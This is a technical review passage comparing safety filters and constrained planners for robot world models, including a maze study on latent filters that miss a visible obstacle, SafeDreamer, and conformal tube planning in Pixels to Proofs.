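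In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws in 480 runs, some with a world model that received images ten steps out of date. In those runs, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulation where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the model was disturbed in similar ways, but it often stalled before finishing.

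Cao and Bansal also prove a loose upper bound on the share of steps with a miss. For their hardware settings and a run of 100 steps, the bound is 62 percent, and it holds with a probability of only 75 percent. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The method can also miss an obstacle that the encoder leaves out, as can any monitor that uses only latents.

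### A block in plain view

Mootz and colleagues tested for that kind of omission in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published in November 2026. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze, and in each episode a block occupies one randomly chosen cell. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity as numbers, along with two successive camera images that clearly show the block. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

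They compared filters on three latents:

- The planner latent comes from a world model that learned without safety labels, using latent prediction and the endpoint inverse dynamics loss of Toso and colleagues.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model with an added loss for predicting the safety label.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder that learned from the safety labels alone.

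The planner used the original world model in every case. The same small classifier, calibrated to a 2 percent target, turned each latent into a filter.

Mootz and colleagues also measured the latents themselves, using an overlap score that, unlike the fiber defect, doesn't require the true state. They sorted the recorded transitions into cells of similar latents and similar actions. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing the nine safe transitions too. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that lie in cells containing a hazard. It equals the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

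A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the hazardous action and accepts the safe one.

| Measurement | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
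| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The planner latent had lost the information about the block, so its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both actions in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. It accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. All three filters still met the 2 percent target to within sampling error, so an engineer who checked only the overall rate would have seen no difference between them.

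The loss probably occurred because the encoder received the ball's position and velocity directly. These numbers are usually enough to predict the ball's motion and work out the pushes, so the encoder could mostly meet the training objective without representing the block. Adding the safety labels to this training changed little. But Mootz and colleagues report only one training run and one weight for the label loss, and a heavier weight might work better.

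Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 percent in contact with the block. The filter on the safety latent removed most of these contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters rejected so many safe actions that the ball got stuck in more than 60 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal. This probably helps explain why they had fewer wall contacts than the filter on the safety latent.

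The size of these differences depends on the settings. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap falls to 84–86 percent for the planner latent and 37 percent for the safety latent. With a target of 20 percent instead of 2 percent, all three filters refuse about 4 percent of safe actions. In the planner runs, the safety latent also used a different classifier, trained together with its encoder. The conformal bound covers the random actions in the recordings but not the actions a planner proposes. All the results come from one environment and one world model.

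### Where safety information can enter

Joint training worked better in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which extended DreamerV3 to predict a cost for events such as hitting an obstacle, alongside images and rewards. One version plans with the cross-entropy method, discarding action sequences whose predicted cost is above a limit and ranking the rest by reward. If too few sequences meet the limit, it ranks all of them by cost. Another version uses the predicted costs to train a policy in imagination. On five image-based navigation tasks, the second version earned about as much reward as earlier model-based methods such as LAMBDA, with 94.3 percent lower costs.

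Unlike the maze model's encoder, SafeDreamer's encoder also has to support image reconstruction. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and latent size both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce costs. This suggests that reconstruction kept information about obstacles in the latent, which cost prediction then used. But SafeDreamer also gathers new data as it learns, including data from its own accidents, so the two studies don't isolate the cause.

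Each of the following approaches requires someone to label the hazard or define its cost.

| Where the safety information enters | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost prediction in a world model that reconstructs images | SafeDreamer | The planner can compare the costs of whole plans | It limits expected cost, and a new hazard requires retraining |
| Classifier on a frozen latent | The Skittles filter | A new hazard leaves the world model unchanged | It can't recover what the encoder has dropped |
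| Label loss added to latent prediction | The jointly trained maze latent | The planner and the filter share one latent | The labels may barely change the latent, as in the maze |
| Separate safety encoder | The safety latent in the maze | It can keep anything the images show | It has no forward model, so it judges only the next action |

### Building the safety check into the plan

A filter steps in only after the planner has proposed a dangerous action. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, instead make the planner search only for plans that remain safe when the model is somewhat wrong. They start from a world model similar to LeWorldModel, freeze it, and proceed as follows:

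1. Train a classifier on the latents of labeled images, and use conformal calibration to make it stricter, so that it accepts few images that violate the constraint.
2. Measure the forward model's errors on transitions that it didn't train on. Use them to draw an ellipsoid around each prediction, large enough to contain the true next latent with a chosen probability.
3. Search for a plan together with a rule for correcting deviations from it. The ellipsoids then determine a tube, which is the set of latents that the robot could reach despite the model's errors.
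4. Accept the plan only if the classifier rates the whole tube as safe and the tube stays within the region that the data cover.

For a plan of $T$ steps and a total failure probability of $\delta$, each ellipsoid may miss the true latent with probability at most $\delta/T$. With ten steps and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 1 percent per step, which requires at least 99 held-out transitions. Nath and colleagues prove that the latents then stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$.

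The proof assumes that the model's errors during planning resemble those on the held-out transitions, but a planner tends to select plans that look better than they are. The region limit in the last step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The theorem also doesn't show that every latent in the tube is safe in reality, because that depends on the encoder and the classifier.

In simulation, the method did much better than the alternatives on two of three tasks. When a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimeters, it reached the goal safely in 94 percent of trials. The same planner with the constraint but without the tube did so in 28 percent, and a reachability filter of Nakamura's kind did so in none. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the rope never touched the obstacle in 35 trials, and the arms reached the goal in 89 percent. With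 so few trials, the true collision rate could be as high as 8 percent. The reachability filter kept the rope clear in only 37 percent of trials. On the remaining task, which limited the angle of an arm's joint, both methods succeeded every time. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real robot arms, but only with a version of the planner that had no safety constraints.

All three constraints apply to something the robot moves itself (a gripper, a rope or a joint). The robot cannot do its task unless the latent represents these things, so a classifier on a frozen latent has information it can use. The block in the maze is a harder case, because the ball can often reach its goal without the latent representing the block.
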